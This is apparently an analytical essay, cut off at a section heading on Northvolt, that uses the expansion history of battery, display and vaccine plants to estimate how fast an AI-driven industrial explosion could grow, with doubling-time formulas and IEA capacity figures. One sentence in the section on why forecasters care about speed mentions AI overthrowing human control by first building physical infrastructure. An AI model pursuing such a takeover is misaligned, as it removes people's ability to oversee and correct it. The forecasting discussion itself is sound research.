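# Past factory expansion in batteries, displays and vaccines as evidence on the speed of an AI-driven industrial explosion

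## What is an industrial explosion, and why compare it with past factory building?

An industrial explosion is fast, self-reinforcing growth of physical production, which could begin once machines can build more machines and factories without human labour. The term comes from *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) at the research organisation Forethought. It is the physical counterpart to the better-known "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. Because an industrial explosion has never happened, forecasts of its speed have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how quickly people have built more factories in the past when they had strong reasons to hurry.

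The idea of an industrial explosion starts from the fact that factories today need workers as well as machines. If a firm that makes machine tools uses its output to equip a second factory, it also needs a second workforce. One firm can hire those workers away from other employers, but a whole economy cannot, so if every industry doubled its factories at once, most of the new ones would stand idle. Modern economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that this is because extra machines are of little use without people to work them.

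Full automation means that AI and robots can do every task needed to build, supply and run factories. It would remove the shortage because the firm could then make its own workers. One factory could produce the machinery, robots and computers for a second, and those two could equip two more. If each round took two years, one factory would become eight after six years and thirty-two after ten. "Factory" here is shorthand for part of a larger system. Davidson and Hadshar expect a network of plants making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and doubt that any single robot will copy itself. A battery plant or a car plant would be one piece of that network.

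Money matters less to the loop than one might think. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, investors divert some of the ordinary economy's output into an autonomous sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. Write K for that sector's capital stock (its plant, machines and robots), g for the rate at which the stock reproduces itself, and I for the yearly investment from outside. Then

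dK/dt = gK + I

and if I is steady and the sector starts from nothing, K(t) = (I/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Doubling I doubles the capital stock at every date, but that brings any given size forward by one doubling time at most, and the long-run growth rate remains g. So the quantity to estimate is g, and g depends on how fast factories can produce factories. Past expansions are evidence about that, though only about parts of it, since each of them concerns one industry.

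The growth rate, g, may not stay constant. If better technology makes robots twice as easy to build, their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would happen after every one to five doublings of the robot population, which would make growth faster than exponential. Past factories were built without such robots, so their records are mostly evidence about the opening phase of an industrial explosion.

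### Three stages and a late start

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems watch through phone cameras and other sensors, advise each worker in real time and coordinate whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a one-off gain of roughly tenfold from this stage, which they get by multiplying rough guesses for the effects of better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving to manual jobs. The second stage is autonomous robot factories, where machines take over the physical work, including building more machines. The third is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machinery does the building. They expect this stage to be the fastest because small things tend to reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do compared with animals. A later Forethought podcast, *When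 will AI transform the physical world?*, calls the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". Past factory building offers some evidence about the first two stages but almost none about the third.

They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the software loop, because machines will take over cognitive tasks before physical ones. AI research tasks are narrower than those on a building site. Computer work also leaves behind far more data than physical work such as pipe fitting, and it isn't slowed by physical obstacles.

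They also expect it to run more slowly, for two reasons. The weaker reason is that robot technology may improve more slowly than AI. AI chips give twice the computation per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while their guess for robot technology is a doubling every one to four years. These ranges overlap, so the comparison is limited evidence. The stronger reason is that physical production involves longer delays. A developer who has trained a capable AI system can run millions of copies straight away, whereas the first perfect humanoid robot would come years before the millionth. Training a system takes months, and building a complex factory usually takes longer. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly finds that, among the feedback loops within AI development, software has the shortest lags and chip production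 has the longest, because making more chips requires building new fabs (chip factories).

### Why forecasters care about the speed

AI runs on chips and electricity, so an industrial explosion that added chip factories and power plants would feed back into AI. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a knowledge worker. The chip might bring in $20 or even $200 an hour, and its owner could spend the difference on more chips. How quickly that money turns into working chips depends on how fast factories can expand production. This speed matters more if software improvements alone are too weak to keep AI progress accelerating, because progress would then have to wait for hardware.

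The value of a lead also depends on how fast output grows. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, an economy that begins expanding two years before an equal-sized rival will produce four times as much by the time the rival starts. If output doubles every five years, the leader is ahead by about 32 per cent. At the thirty-year doubling time typical of recent history, the gap is about 5 per cent. Four times the production of drones and shells would affect military planning in a way that a 5 per cent lead would not. Davidson and Hadshar also worry about the AI systems themselves, because many of the ways AI could overthrow human control depend on physical infrastructure that it would first have to build.

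A productive lead may not last, though. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats copying as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could pull away for good. Laggards can buy, steal or reverse-engineer what the leader invents, and whichever country leads, many of the existing factories where AI-designed machines would be built are elsewhere. The essay tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow everyone else only by making a concerted effort to keep its technology at home. A reader of the forum version replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they would fall far behind an economy moving a hundred times faster. That reply is persuasive only if growth is very fast, so the dispute again depends on the doubling time.

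### What a past record can establish

Binder uses government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, and finds that output could double about once a year. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. Historical cases are a useful check on this kind of work because they include late deliveries, failed batches and months spent waiting for a permit, much of which an economy-wide table averages out.

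Forecasters call a set of past cases used in this way a reference class. Denain and Rivière (2026) assembled one for robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI. They collected episodes, mostly from wartime, in which a sudden shock forced manufacturers to produce far more of a complicated good, and compared output growth before and after the shock. They could not tell whether the resulting rates were optimistic or pessimistic for robots. Robot production might grow faster because demand for a machine that replaces manual workers might exceed anything in their sample. It might also grow more slowly, because wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and companies in a commercial boom have no such power.

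The comparison is difficult partly because people use past cases as proof that a speed is possible, as a prior, or as an upper bound, and do not always distinguish these uses. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a speed is possible, even if it was chosen because it was the fastest. A prior is an estimate, with its spread, made before weighing the details of the new case. It requires more evidence, because slow and failed expansions count as much as quick ones. An upper bound is a speed that the new case cannot exceed, or is very unlikely to. A list of cases cannot establish one without a reason why nobody could have gone faster and a reason to think the same obstacle will apply to the new case.

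According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, so people can build a large car factory in under a year. Eight months would still be a poor prior for a new factory, because the usual figure in China is ten to twelve months and most Western countries need two years or more. It is also not an upper bound on speed. We can't tell from it what prevented a seven-month build, and Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months for a Chinese plant when money is not a constraint.

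The fastest growth on record is not necessarily the fastest possible. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, used animals to estimate how fast tiny self-copying machines might eventually multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the paper proposed days or weeks as an upper bound on the speed of robot doublings. In the comments under the forum version, a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, and compared the claim to treating the cheetah as the limit on how fast a robot can run. One co-author agreed that "upper bound" was wrong. He also declined to treat the flies as straightforward proof that such speeds are possible, since a fly copies only itself, while an industrial machine has to be able to help rebuild an entire economy. A record shows that a speed is possible only for the task that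 was actually done, so a vaccine plant built quickly doesn't prove that a chip fab could be built as fast.

### Why batteries, displays and vaccines

The same paper cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents for goods in heavy demand that doubled in quantity about every two years. These examples make such growth rates somewhat more plausible. But phone sales can double without the number of phone factories doubling, and three famous successes are a biased sample.

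Batteries, flat-panel displays and emergency vaccines allow a closer look at the factories. All three are technically demanding to make. Battery plants have to coat long strips of foil evenly and keep moisture away from their materials, display makers pattern transistors onto large sheets of glass in cleanrooms, and vaccine producers must keep their process sterile and satisfy a regulator as well as a customer. Firms in each industry built or fitted out many similar plants, so it is reasonable to speak of copying a factory. Each industry also expanded fast, vaccine makers because of a public emergency and battery and display makers to serve growing markets. This difference helps separate what limited the pace of expansion from what merely accompanied it.

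The sample leaves out chipmaking because whether it can keep up is disputed. In a comment on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), a reader suggested that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips might be the main bottleneck on doubling everything else. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the physical capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry can make up for long lead times by starting more plants. The reader still doubted that more spending could expand such a complex sector so much. Basing the general estimate on the history of chip fabs would assume an answer to that dispute. It seems better to find out how fast other advanced industries have expanded, and then ask separately whether fabs resemble them.

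Choosing industries because they grew fast is a good way to show that a given speed is possible, but it biases any prior upward. Robotic arms are a useful corrective. They are advanced, valuable and long established, yet Denain and Rivière estimate that their annual production currently takes about eight years to double.

A larger gap is that no fully automated industry exists. Binder acknowledges that the factories and machines needed for one have yet to be built, so the records all come from plants that people designed, built and ran. They could therefore understate how fast an automated industry would grow. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* lists things a mining company pays for only because it employs humans, among them offices for managers, cabs for drivers, payroll systems and lunch. An automated mine could put those resources into more mining. The records could also overstate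 the speed of growth, because a battery maker that doubled its capacity in the past drew its engineers, steel and machine tools from a much larger economy that was growing at a few per cent a year. If every industry tried to double at once, there would be no larger economy to supply them.

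## How is a factory replication rate measured?

The speed at which factories multiply can mean four things: how long it takes to copy one plant, how many plants are built at once, how quickly an industry doubles, and how quickly capital produces new capital of equal value. These measures can differ severalfold within the same industry, so a figure for one is poor evidence about another.

Replication time runs from the decision to copy a factory until the copy matches the original's output. Most of it is build time, from groundbreaking to first product, and ramp time, from first product to planned output at an acceptable yield (the share of units good enough to sell). The rest is planning and permitting. Published figures often cover only part of the replication time. The eight months for Tesla's Shanghai plant run to trial production, while Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*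 counts only the 168 days of construction. Neither figure includes the ramp, which can be the longest part. *Global EV Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency's yearly survey of electric vehicles, reports that most battery plants can take more than five years from the start of operations to approach their nominal output.

The number of plants under construction at once matters as much as the time each one takes to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure, would require roughly 110 million square feet of factory floor, or twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each plant took a year to build, a single crew building them in turn would need twenty years. Twenty crews could finish in one year, but this would require about 40,000 construction workers at the same time.

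An industry's doubling time is useful only if we specify what is doubling. Output can grow without any new plants, because a factory that runs forty hours a week could in principle make about four times as much by running all 168, though this increase is available only once. Parts of an economy also grow at different speeds. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and primary metals double within months while utilities lag behind, so Binder sees no single date when "the economy" doubles.

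The last quantity is a kind of payback time. Suppose machines worth $1 million produce another $1 million worth of machines every year, after replacing whatever wears out. Their payback time is one year. If each new machine could start work at once, the stock would double in about eight months, because the new machines would help make more.

A payback time has to include everything needed to make the copy. Binder calculates in Part 1 that a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 to make and does $260,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about six weeks. But his central estimate of the doubling time for round-the-clock operation is about ten and a half months, which includes the steel, machine tools and buildings needed to make more robots but makes no allowance for delays.

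### Who copies a battery plant?

A battery plant makes cells, but it cannot pour concrete or build the machines that coat its foil, so battery plants cannot produce more battery plants on their own. Construction firms and equipment makers build the new plants, and the battery company pays them from its sales or with investors' money.

Binder's figures give a rough idea of how much of the work these other firms do. Construction now accounts for 4.7 per cent of American output and machinery for 1.1 per cent. In the fastest-growing automated economy he models in Part 1, their shares are 19.5 and 17.1 per cent. Equipment makers also matter after a plant opens. The IEA reports that even experienced battery producers ramp up more slowly in regions with less mature battery industries, partly because fewer equipment makers are nearby to fix problems quickly.

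The doubling time of the battery industry therefore measures how quickly the surrounding economy supplied it with working plants. The industry can grow faster than capital in general can reproduce. If equipment makers went from selling a tenth of their output to battery companies to selling them all of it, they could equip ten times as many battery plants without growing. The industry can also grow more slowly, because companies stop building when they doubt that they can sell the cells.

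### From annual multipliers to doubling times

Records of industrial growth usually come as an annual multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. If output multiplies by m each year, it has multiplied by m^t after t years. Setting m^t equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual multiplier)

Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European artillery shell production grew by a factor of 1.7 a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, doubling about every 16 months. They estimate that American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 2.8 a year in the Second World War, doubling about every 8 months. Both rates are averages, and output may have jumped when a plant opened and barely changed between openings.

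For slow-growing industries, the doubling time is very sensitive to the multiplier, so a measurement error of a few percentage points can change the result by several months. Demand for electric-vehicle batteries rose by 25 per cent in 2024, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2025* (2025). At a steady 25 per cent a year, demand would double every 37 months, compared with every 32 months at 30 per cent.

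Under this formula, one demand shock can also shorten doubling times by very different amounts in two industries. Denain and Rivière measure a shock by how much it raises the annual multiplier. Drone production currently doubles about every 33 months, and production of four-legged robots about every 10 months. If a shock made both multipliers 1.7 times as large, the doubling time would fall by two-thirds for drones, to about 11 months, but only to about 6 months for four-legged robots.

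Some sources, such as Binder, give a continuous growth rate instead. A continuous rate of 1 a year means output multiplies by e, or about 2.7, over the year. Readers can easily mistake this for growth of 100 per cent a year, which only doubles output. For a continuous annual rate g, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, divided by g.

### What a delay does to growth

In the previous section's growth equation, new capital starts producing as soon as it exists. In practice, machines have to be shipped to a site, and a building has to be built to house them. In an appendix to Part 1, Binder treats this construction lag as a pure delay: a good produced today enters service only after a time τ.

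Let K(t) be the capital in use at time t, and suppose that each unit yields k units of new capital a year after replacing what wears out. The payback time is then 1/k. Capital that enters service today was made by the stock that was in use a time τ ago, so

dK/dt = k·K(t − τ)

If K grows steadily at a rate g, the stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) when today's new capital was made. Substituting K = K₀e^(gt) into the equation gives

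g = k·e^(−gτ)

The unknown g appears on both sides, but the equation is easy to solve numerically. As g increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. The table gives the result for two values of k, with and without a lag.

| Yield k (per year) | Lag τ | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time of capital | Capital on order per unit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
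| 1 | none | 1.00 | 8 months | 0 |
| 1 | half a year | 0.70 | 12 months | 0.4 |
| 1 | two years | 0.43 | 20 months | 1.3 |
| 4 | none | 4.00 | 2 months | 0 |
| 4 | half a year | 1.71 | 5 months | 1.3 |
| 4 | two years | 0.80 | 10 months | 4.0 |

Making capital four times as productive makes growth four times as fast if there is no lag, but with a two-year lag it only halves the doubling time, from 20 months to 10. Taking logarithms and rearranging the equation gives g = ln(k/g)/τ, which shows why. The yield k is inside a logarithm, so even large increases in it have modest effects, while the lag τ divides the whole expression. If k rose to 100, so that capital could produce its own value in under four days, the stock would still take about four months to double with a two-year lag. Cutting the lag to six months while keeping k at 4 would shorten the doubling time by nearly as much as this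 25-fold increase in yield.

A delay permanently lowers the growth rate of an economy that keeps growing exponentially, because reinvestment in such an economy has no diminishing returns. In the standard Solow-Swan model of economic growth, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so the economy eventually settles at a fixed level. Ferrara et al. (2013) point out that a delay does not change that level.

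Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, analysed a growth model in which output is proportional to capital and new capital takes time to build. He proved that the model has a single steady growth path and that the economy oscillates as it approaches that path. Similar oscillations could distort short industrial records, because plants that companies start in the same year tend to open together. Two or three years of data can therefore show growth well above or below the rate the industry can sustain.

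The lag in the equation is also shorter than the time it takes to build a plant, because companies commit money and materials gradually. In Binder's example of a six-month project, the first materials are tied up for six months, while the last go in just before the project is finished. He therefore sets the effective lag at about half the construction time. A two-year build then has a lag of roughly one year, which gives doubling times of about 15 months at k = 1 and 7 months at k = 4.

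A slow ramp-up adds to the lag. If a plant's output rises steadily from zero to full production over five years, it loses as much output as if it had stood idle for two and a half years and then started at full production. That delay is longer than the effective lag from a two-year build. For such a plant, getting the process to work sooner would help more than constructing the building faster.

### Why two-year plants allow one-year doublings

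If a plant takes two years to build, an industry can still more than double in two years, because companies can start as many plants at once as they can pay for and equip. Doubling every two years would be the limit if companies could build only one new plant at a time for each existing one.

An industry can double in less time than it takes to build a plant if it has enough plants under construction. For example, an industry with 100 plants that doubles every year has 200 after one year, 400 after two and 800 after three. If each plant takes two years to build, the industry must start 400 plants in the first year for them to open in the third. It begins that first year with 100 plants in operation and 300 already under construction. In general, if plants take time T to build and the industry doubles every D, it needs 2^(T/D) − 1 plants under construction for each one in operation. With two-year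 builds, that ratio is three if the industry doubles every year and fifteen if it doubles every six months.

If an industry with 100 plants and none under construction broke ground on 700 at once, it would get no output from new plants for two years, and then it would have eight times as many plants as before. That averages out to a doubling every eight months over the two years. Denain and Rivière therefore treat build time as an initial delay, during which robot output cannot grow much faster than its current trend.

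Starting so many plants means funding three unfinished plants from the earnings of each finished one, or finding investors to fund them. It also requires enough construction crews, and equipment makers who can supply 400 plants this year and 800 the next. Builders must commit to a design before earlier plants have shown that it works, which is a serious risk if those plants take years to reach full output. Whoever funds the plants must also expect customers to want the product. The IEA reports that recent policy changes have lowered expectations of electric-vehicle demand in the United States, and that battery producers there now find it harder to justify further investment.

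### Small bases, nameplates and announcements

A correctly calculated doubling time can still mislead if the industry was tiny when the count began. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production has been doubling every six months. If that trend continued, production would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Based on their estimate of robot output per square foot of factory, the next doubling would require about 180,000 square feet, or two to three buildings the size of RoboFab, a humanoid plant run by the company Agility. The last doubling before production reached 75 million would require about 75 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, also within six months.

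Small industries can also buy from suppliers that grew by serving other customers. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, gear units that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's existing reducer output would be enough for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year if robot makers could buy all of it. That is about thirty times current humanoid production, which leaves room for five doublings, or two and a half years of growth at the present pace. After that, growth could continue only if reducer makers expanded too, as Denain and Rivière expect.

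They call the humanoid trend "probably anomalous", partly because most buyers today want the robots for research or marketing. They still count it as some evidence, since humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage. But it is weak evidence of how quickly an industry can add large factories. An industry's record becomes useful for measuring that once each doubling requires several new full-sized plants.

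Nameplate capacity, the output a plant is designed for, can also be well above what the plant actually produces. The IEA puts the world's nameplate capacity for lithium-ion batteries at more than 4 terawatt-hours a year at the end of 2025. (One terawatt-hour is enough for roughly 15 million electric cars.) Electric vehicles sold that year contained 1.2 terawatt-hours of batteries and accounted for over 70 per cent of all batteries deployed, so the total deployed was at most about 1.7 terawatt-hours, or around 40 per cent of nameplate capacity. Plants that opened late in the year had little time to produce anything, but even the average capacity over 2025 was about twice the amount deployed. These totals don't show how much of the gap comes from plants that are unable to run at full output and how much from a lack of orders.

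If output is always the same fraction of capacity, both double at the same speed, so the gap between them doesn't distort the measured growth rate. That was roughly the case worldwide in 2025, when nameplate capacity and electric-vehicle battery deployment each grew by about 30 per cent. In the United States, however, capacity grew by about half, which would mean doubling about every 20 months, while deployment in electric vehicles stagnated. Deployment is an imperfect measure of American output because it includes imported batteries and excludes those for the power grid, but nameplate capacity alone would not have shown the slowdown.

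Announced plants are even weaker evidence. According to Denain and Rivière, RoboFab has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but makes between 150 and 500, so counting it at its target would overstate its output at least twentyfold. Growth rates for a whole industry can also rest on announcements, as with sodium-ion batteries, which use sodium in place of lithium. The IEA puts existing sodium-ion capacity at just over 1 per cent of lithium-ion capacity, and the projects announced for 2030 at about 7 per cent of the lithium-ion capacity committed for that year. Even if lithium-ion capacity did not grow, sodium-ion capacity would have to double roughly every two years to reach that share. Companies can still cancel those plants, and several carmakers have already scaled back or left joint battery projects.

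Announcements can also understate future capacity. If a plant takes a year to build, a company that wants it running in 2030 doesn't need to announce it before 2028, so a list compiled in 2026 will leave it out.

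## How fast have battery and display factories multiplied?

Battery manufacturing capacity has grown faster than companies planned and industry experts expected. According to Tech Brew's *the global race for battery production is underway* (2022), the world could make about 630 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries a year in 2020. Companies' announced plans would have raised that to about 2,300 GWh by 2025, and industry experts expected about 3,400 GWh by the end of the decade. Capacity passed 2,300 GWh in 2023 and 3,400 GWh in 2025.

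### Battery capacity from 2020 to 2025

The table follows the world's nameplate capacity for lithium-ion batteries, starting from Tech Brew's figure and continuing with the IEA's.

| Year | Capacity at the end of the year | Growth during the year | Doubling time of capacity at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 630 GWh | | |
| 2021 | 900–970 GWh | 43–54% | 19–23 months |
| 2022 | 1,550 GWh | 60–72% | 15–18 months |
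| 2023 | about 2,500 GWh | about 45% | 22 months |
| 2024 | 3,300 GWh | almost 30% | 32 months |
| 2025 | more than 4,000 GWh | about 30% | 32 months |

The ranges for 2021 and 2022 come from a mismatch in the IEA's figures. *The State of Clean Technology Manufacturing* (IEA, 2023) reports that companies added 580 GWh of capacity during 2022. The IEA's November update puts total capacity at 1,550 GWh at the end of that year, which leaves 970 GWh for the end of 2021. But the IEA also says capacity grew by 72 per cent in 2022, which implies about 900 GWh at the end of 2021.

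Battery manufacturing capacity grew by about 45 per cent in 2023, based on figures in the IEA's *Advancing Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2024). Companies added almost 780 GWh that year, bringing the total to around 2,500 GWh, which implies about 1,720 GWh at the end of 2022. The earlier report gave only 1,550 GWh for that date. Comparing the new total with this older figure overstates growth, at 61 per cent, because part of the difference is a correction to the count.

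From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, capacity roughly quadrupled, doubling about every 18 months. If the IEA's upward revision also applies to earlier years, the starting capacity was nearer 760 GWh and the doubling time was about 21 months. Over all five years, the doubling time was 22 to 25 months, depending on which starting capacity is right.

To keep doubling at the same pace, an industry has to add more capacity each year than it did the year before. Battery makers did this through 2023, adding about 310 GWh in 2021, 580 GWh in 2022 and 780 GWh in 2023. In 2024 they added between 750 and 800 GWh, so growth in that year was closer to linear than exponential. The 2025 total is too heavily rounded to show whether additions rose again.

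Percentage growth can also be a poor guide to where most capacity was added. The IEA reports that in 2025 capacity grew by just over 25 per cent in China and by about 50 per cent in the United States and the European Union. But China started the year with about 2,800 GWh, so its slower growth added around 700 GWh, compared with roughly 100 GWh in the United States. Capacity outside the largest producing regions almost doubled, but much of that increase came from a single plant in Sunderland, England, so it is weak evidence of how fast a large industry can grow.

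### What the new plants cost

Investment in battery factories grew by around 60 per cent in 2023, to $110 billion, according to the IEA. Nearly 70 per cent of that money went into plants due to open in 2024, so companies spent most of it less than two years before they expected production to begin. This is weak evidence about build time, because the opening dates were only plans, but it suggests that companies don't usually wait many years for a battery plant to open after investing in it.

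These figures also give a rough estimate of how fast the industry could have grown on its own profits. If the $110 billion paid for about as much capacity as companies opened in the following year, each GWh of annual capacity cost around $140 million. The IEA's *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026) values the world market at over $150 billion in 2025, or about $90 million for each GWh deployed. China's CATL, the world's largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18 per cent that year. A plant running at full output with the same margin would earn about $16 million a year per GWh of capacity, and its profits would take eight or nine years to cover the cost of an identical plant.

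Even if every plant earned that much and owners reinvested all of it, capacity would double only about every six years. This estimate is crude because it ignores taxes and combines costs and prices from different years. Plants in the United States and Europe cost 70 to 130 per cent more per unit of capacity than those in China, so a Chinese company could double its capacity faster than this average. Still, six years is so much longer than 18 months that outside money must have paid for much of the expansion.

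### Battery output and its fastest year

In the IEA's output figures, world battery production grew fastest in 2022. According to the IEA's 2023 report, it rose from 340 GWh in 2021 to 660 GWh in 2022. That is a 1.94-fold increase, or a doubling time of about 12.5 months.

There are two reasons to doubt this rate. Around 90 per cent of the batteries were meant for vehicles, but electric car sales rose by only 55 per cent that year. Larger batteries or growing stocks might explain some of the difference. The IEA also reported a year later that production had risen 45 per cent to more than 800 GWh in 2023, which implies only about 550 GWh for 2022. If the figure for 2021 was right, output grew by about 62 per cent in 2022, a doubling time of 17 months. A safer estimate leaves out the disputed 2022 figure. From 340 GWh in 2021 to 800 GWh in 2023, output doubled about every 19 months.

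Organisations differ in their estimates of the industry's size. The IEA puts 2023 production at a little over 800 GWh, while Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *How the world reached 1 TWh of battery production* puts it at one terawatt-hour (TWh), or 1,000 GWh. McKerracher, in *China Already Makes as Many Batteries as the Entire World Wants*, gives BloombergNEF's estimate of 2023 demand as around 950 GWh. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each organisation counts, since phones and laptops also use lithium-ion batteries.

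Rounding can also exaggerate growth. Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025* cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that demand exceeded 1 TWh in 2024 and reached nearly 1.6 TWh in 2025. Treating the 2024 figure as exactly 1 TWh gives growth of almost 60 per cent, about twice the rate in Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global lithium ion battery demand rose 29% in 2025*. The two rates would agree if "exceeded 1 TWh" meant about 1.24 TWh.

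Batteries for electric vehicles have a longer record. ChinaEVHome's *Global EV battery installations hit 1,187 GWh in 2025* (2026) reproduces a series from SNE Research, a South Korean market research firm, in which installations grew from about 59 GWh in 2017 to 1,187 GWh in 2025. That is an average of 45.5 per cent a year, or a doubling every 22 months. Growth in the last year was slower, at 31.7 per cent, or a doubling every 30 months.

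Vehicle batteries had their fastest three years of growth from 2020 to 2023, when demand doubled every 16 to 17 months. The IEA estimates that deployment in 2025 was 1.2 TWh, more than seven times the 2020 level, which puts 2020 at no more than about 170 GWh. The electronics company Delta puts 2020 production at 160 GWh. Working back from the IEA's estimate for 2024 gives demand of about 760 GWh in 2023.

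That result depends somewhat on the starting year. Production grew by only a third in 2020, so starting in 2019 lengthens the doubling time to about 18 months over four years. Growth also slowed within the period. The IEA reports that deployment grew by 40 per cent in 2023, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months during 2021 and 2022 and 25 months in 2023.

Growth has not returned to those rates. The IEA expects vehicle battery deployment to reach almost 3 TWh by 2030 under current policies, which would mean a doubling time of nearly four years.

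### The long run and the small base

Demand for lithium-ion batteries has grown quickly for most of the time since they went on sale in 1991. The IEA's *The rise of lithium-ion batteries* (2026) puts demand in 2025 at almost 1,000 times its 2000 level, which means it doubled about every 30 months. RMI, an energy research organisation, likewise finds that battery sales doubled every two to three years for three decades, growing by 33 per cent a year on average and by closer to 40 per cent in the most recent decade it covers. The boom that began in 2020 was therefore faster than the long-run trend, but less than twice as fast.

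Some early growth rates were higher. The US Department of Energy's *Japan Produced the Most Automotive Lithium-ion Batteries by Capacity in 2014* (2016) puts world production of vehicle battery cells at 5.4 GWh in 2014. If production reached 160 GWh in 2020, it doubled about every 15 months.

The small starting point explains much of this growth. CATL's site at Fuding, in south-eastern China, has a planned capacity of 120 GWh a year. At full output, it could make 22 times as many cells as the world's vehicle battery industry did in 2014. The first few doublings required less new factory space than a single large company now builds in a year. The 2014 figure may also be too low, since it attributes only 0.8 GWh to China, in which case growth was slower than it appears.

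China's expansion started from a similarly small base. The IEA reports that electric vehicle sales there rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2013 to over 300,000 in 2016, helped by subsidies and tax exemptions. Sales therefore doubled about every nine months. The number of Chinese battery manufacturers tripled between 2013 and 2015 and peaked at 217 in 2016. Many of these companies must have been small, because the world's vehicles used only about 59 GWh of batteries in 2017.

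One use of batteries can also grow much faster than the factories that supply it. The IEA reports that installations of batteries for storing electricity grew more than 20-fold in five years, a doubling time of less than 14 months. But storage accounts for only a little over 15 per cent of the batteries deployed, and companies can supply more cells for it without building new plants, by using plants they built to supply carmakers. In the United States, producers such as LG Energy Solution and Ford reassigned more than 50 GWh of capacity in 2025 to a type of battery common in storage.

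### CATL

One company can grow faster than its industry by taking customers from competitors. According to electrive's *SNE Research* (2026), CATL's output of vehicle batteries rose 35.7 per cent, from 342.5 GWh in 2024 to 464.7 GWh in 2025. At that rate, its output would double every 27 months, compared with 30 months for the market as a whole. CATL's market share grew from 38.0 to 39.2 per cent.

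These figures measure batteries supplied for vehicles, so they don't show how much factory capacity CATL added. The increase of 122 GWh in one year is slightly more than the planned capacity of the whole Fuding site. At this size, doubling supply would require nearly four sites like Fuding, if each ran at full output. CATL's 27-month doubling time is therefore better evidence about large factories than the faster rates of the 2010s, although it is based on only one year of growth.

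CATL is also a poor guide to how a typical company would do. It has been consistently profitable, with operating margins of 10 to 15 per cent from 2020 to 2024, while some competitors have made repeated losses. World totals are less biased in this respect because they include companies that grew slowly or failed.

### How long do individual plants take?

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, the usual benchmark for fast construction, took eight months to reach trial production by Denain and Rivière's count. Binder gives 168 days, which accounts of the project usually describe as working days. At five working days a week, that is nearly eight months, so the two figures probably cover about the same period. If Binder's figure is instead in calendar days, it amounts to five and a half months, which leaves two and a half months for finishing and testing the production line. Eight months is the safer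 figure to use.

Large battery plants are expected to take much longer to reach full output. In early 2023, the IEA listed when each major battery project was due to be completed and when it was due to reach maximum output. CATL's 100 GWh plant in Debrecen, Hungary, was due for completion in 2025 and maximum output in 2028. Tesla's 85 GWh plant near Berlin was due for completion in 2024 but not expected to reach maximum output until after 2030. LG Energy Solution's 115 GWh plant in Wrocław, Poland, was already operating and was due to reach maximum output in 2025.

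The same list has 11 large solar-panel plants that had not yet opened. Their owners expected all of them to reach maximum output within three years of completion, and three of them in the year of completion. So not all large factories have the long delay seen at battery plants. Some of that delay may come from building in stages, since a company can open the first production lines at a site years before it installs the last ones. The solar-panel dates were also forecasts, which companies often miss.

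Yield accounts for another part of the delay. Average yields in China are well above 90 per cent, according to the IEA, whereas new producers often scrap far more of their output. A plant with enough machinery to make 50 GWh of cells a year has 30 GWh to sell at a yield of 60 per cent and 45 GWh at 90 per cent, an increase of half without any new machines. Raising yield is hard at this scale because a 50 GWh plant can make up to 10 million small cylindrical cells a day, so a fault that affects 1 per cent of them can spoil 100,000 a day.

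Battery output can lag far behind capacity, even at a company that builds as quickly as Tesla. North American companies owned over 35 per cent of US battery capacity in 2025, excluding joint ventures with Asian producers, and most of this was Tesla's. The IEA estimates that these companies made only about 3 per cent of the batteries in electric vehicles sold that year. Tesla began large-scale production of its own cells in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from Panasonic, LG Energy Solution and CATL.

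### A failed ramp at Northvolt

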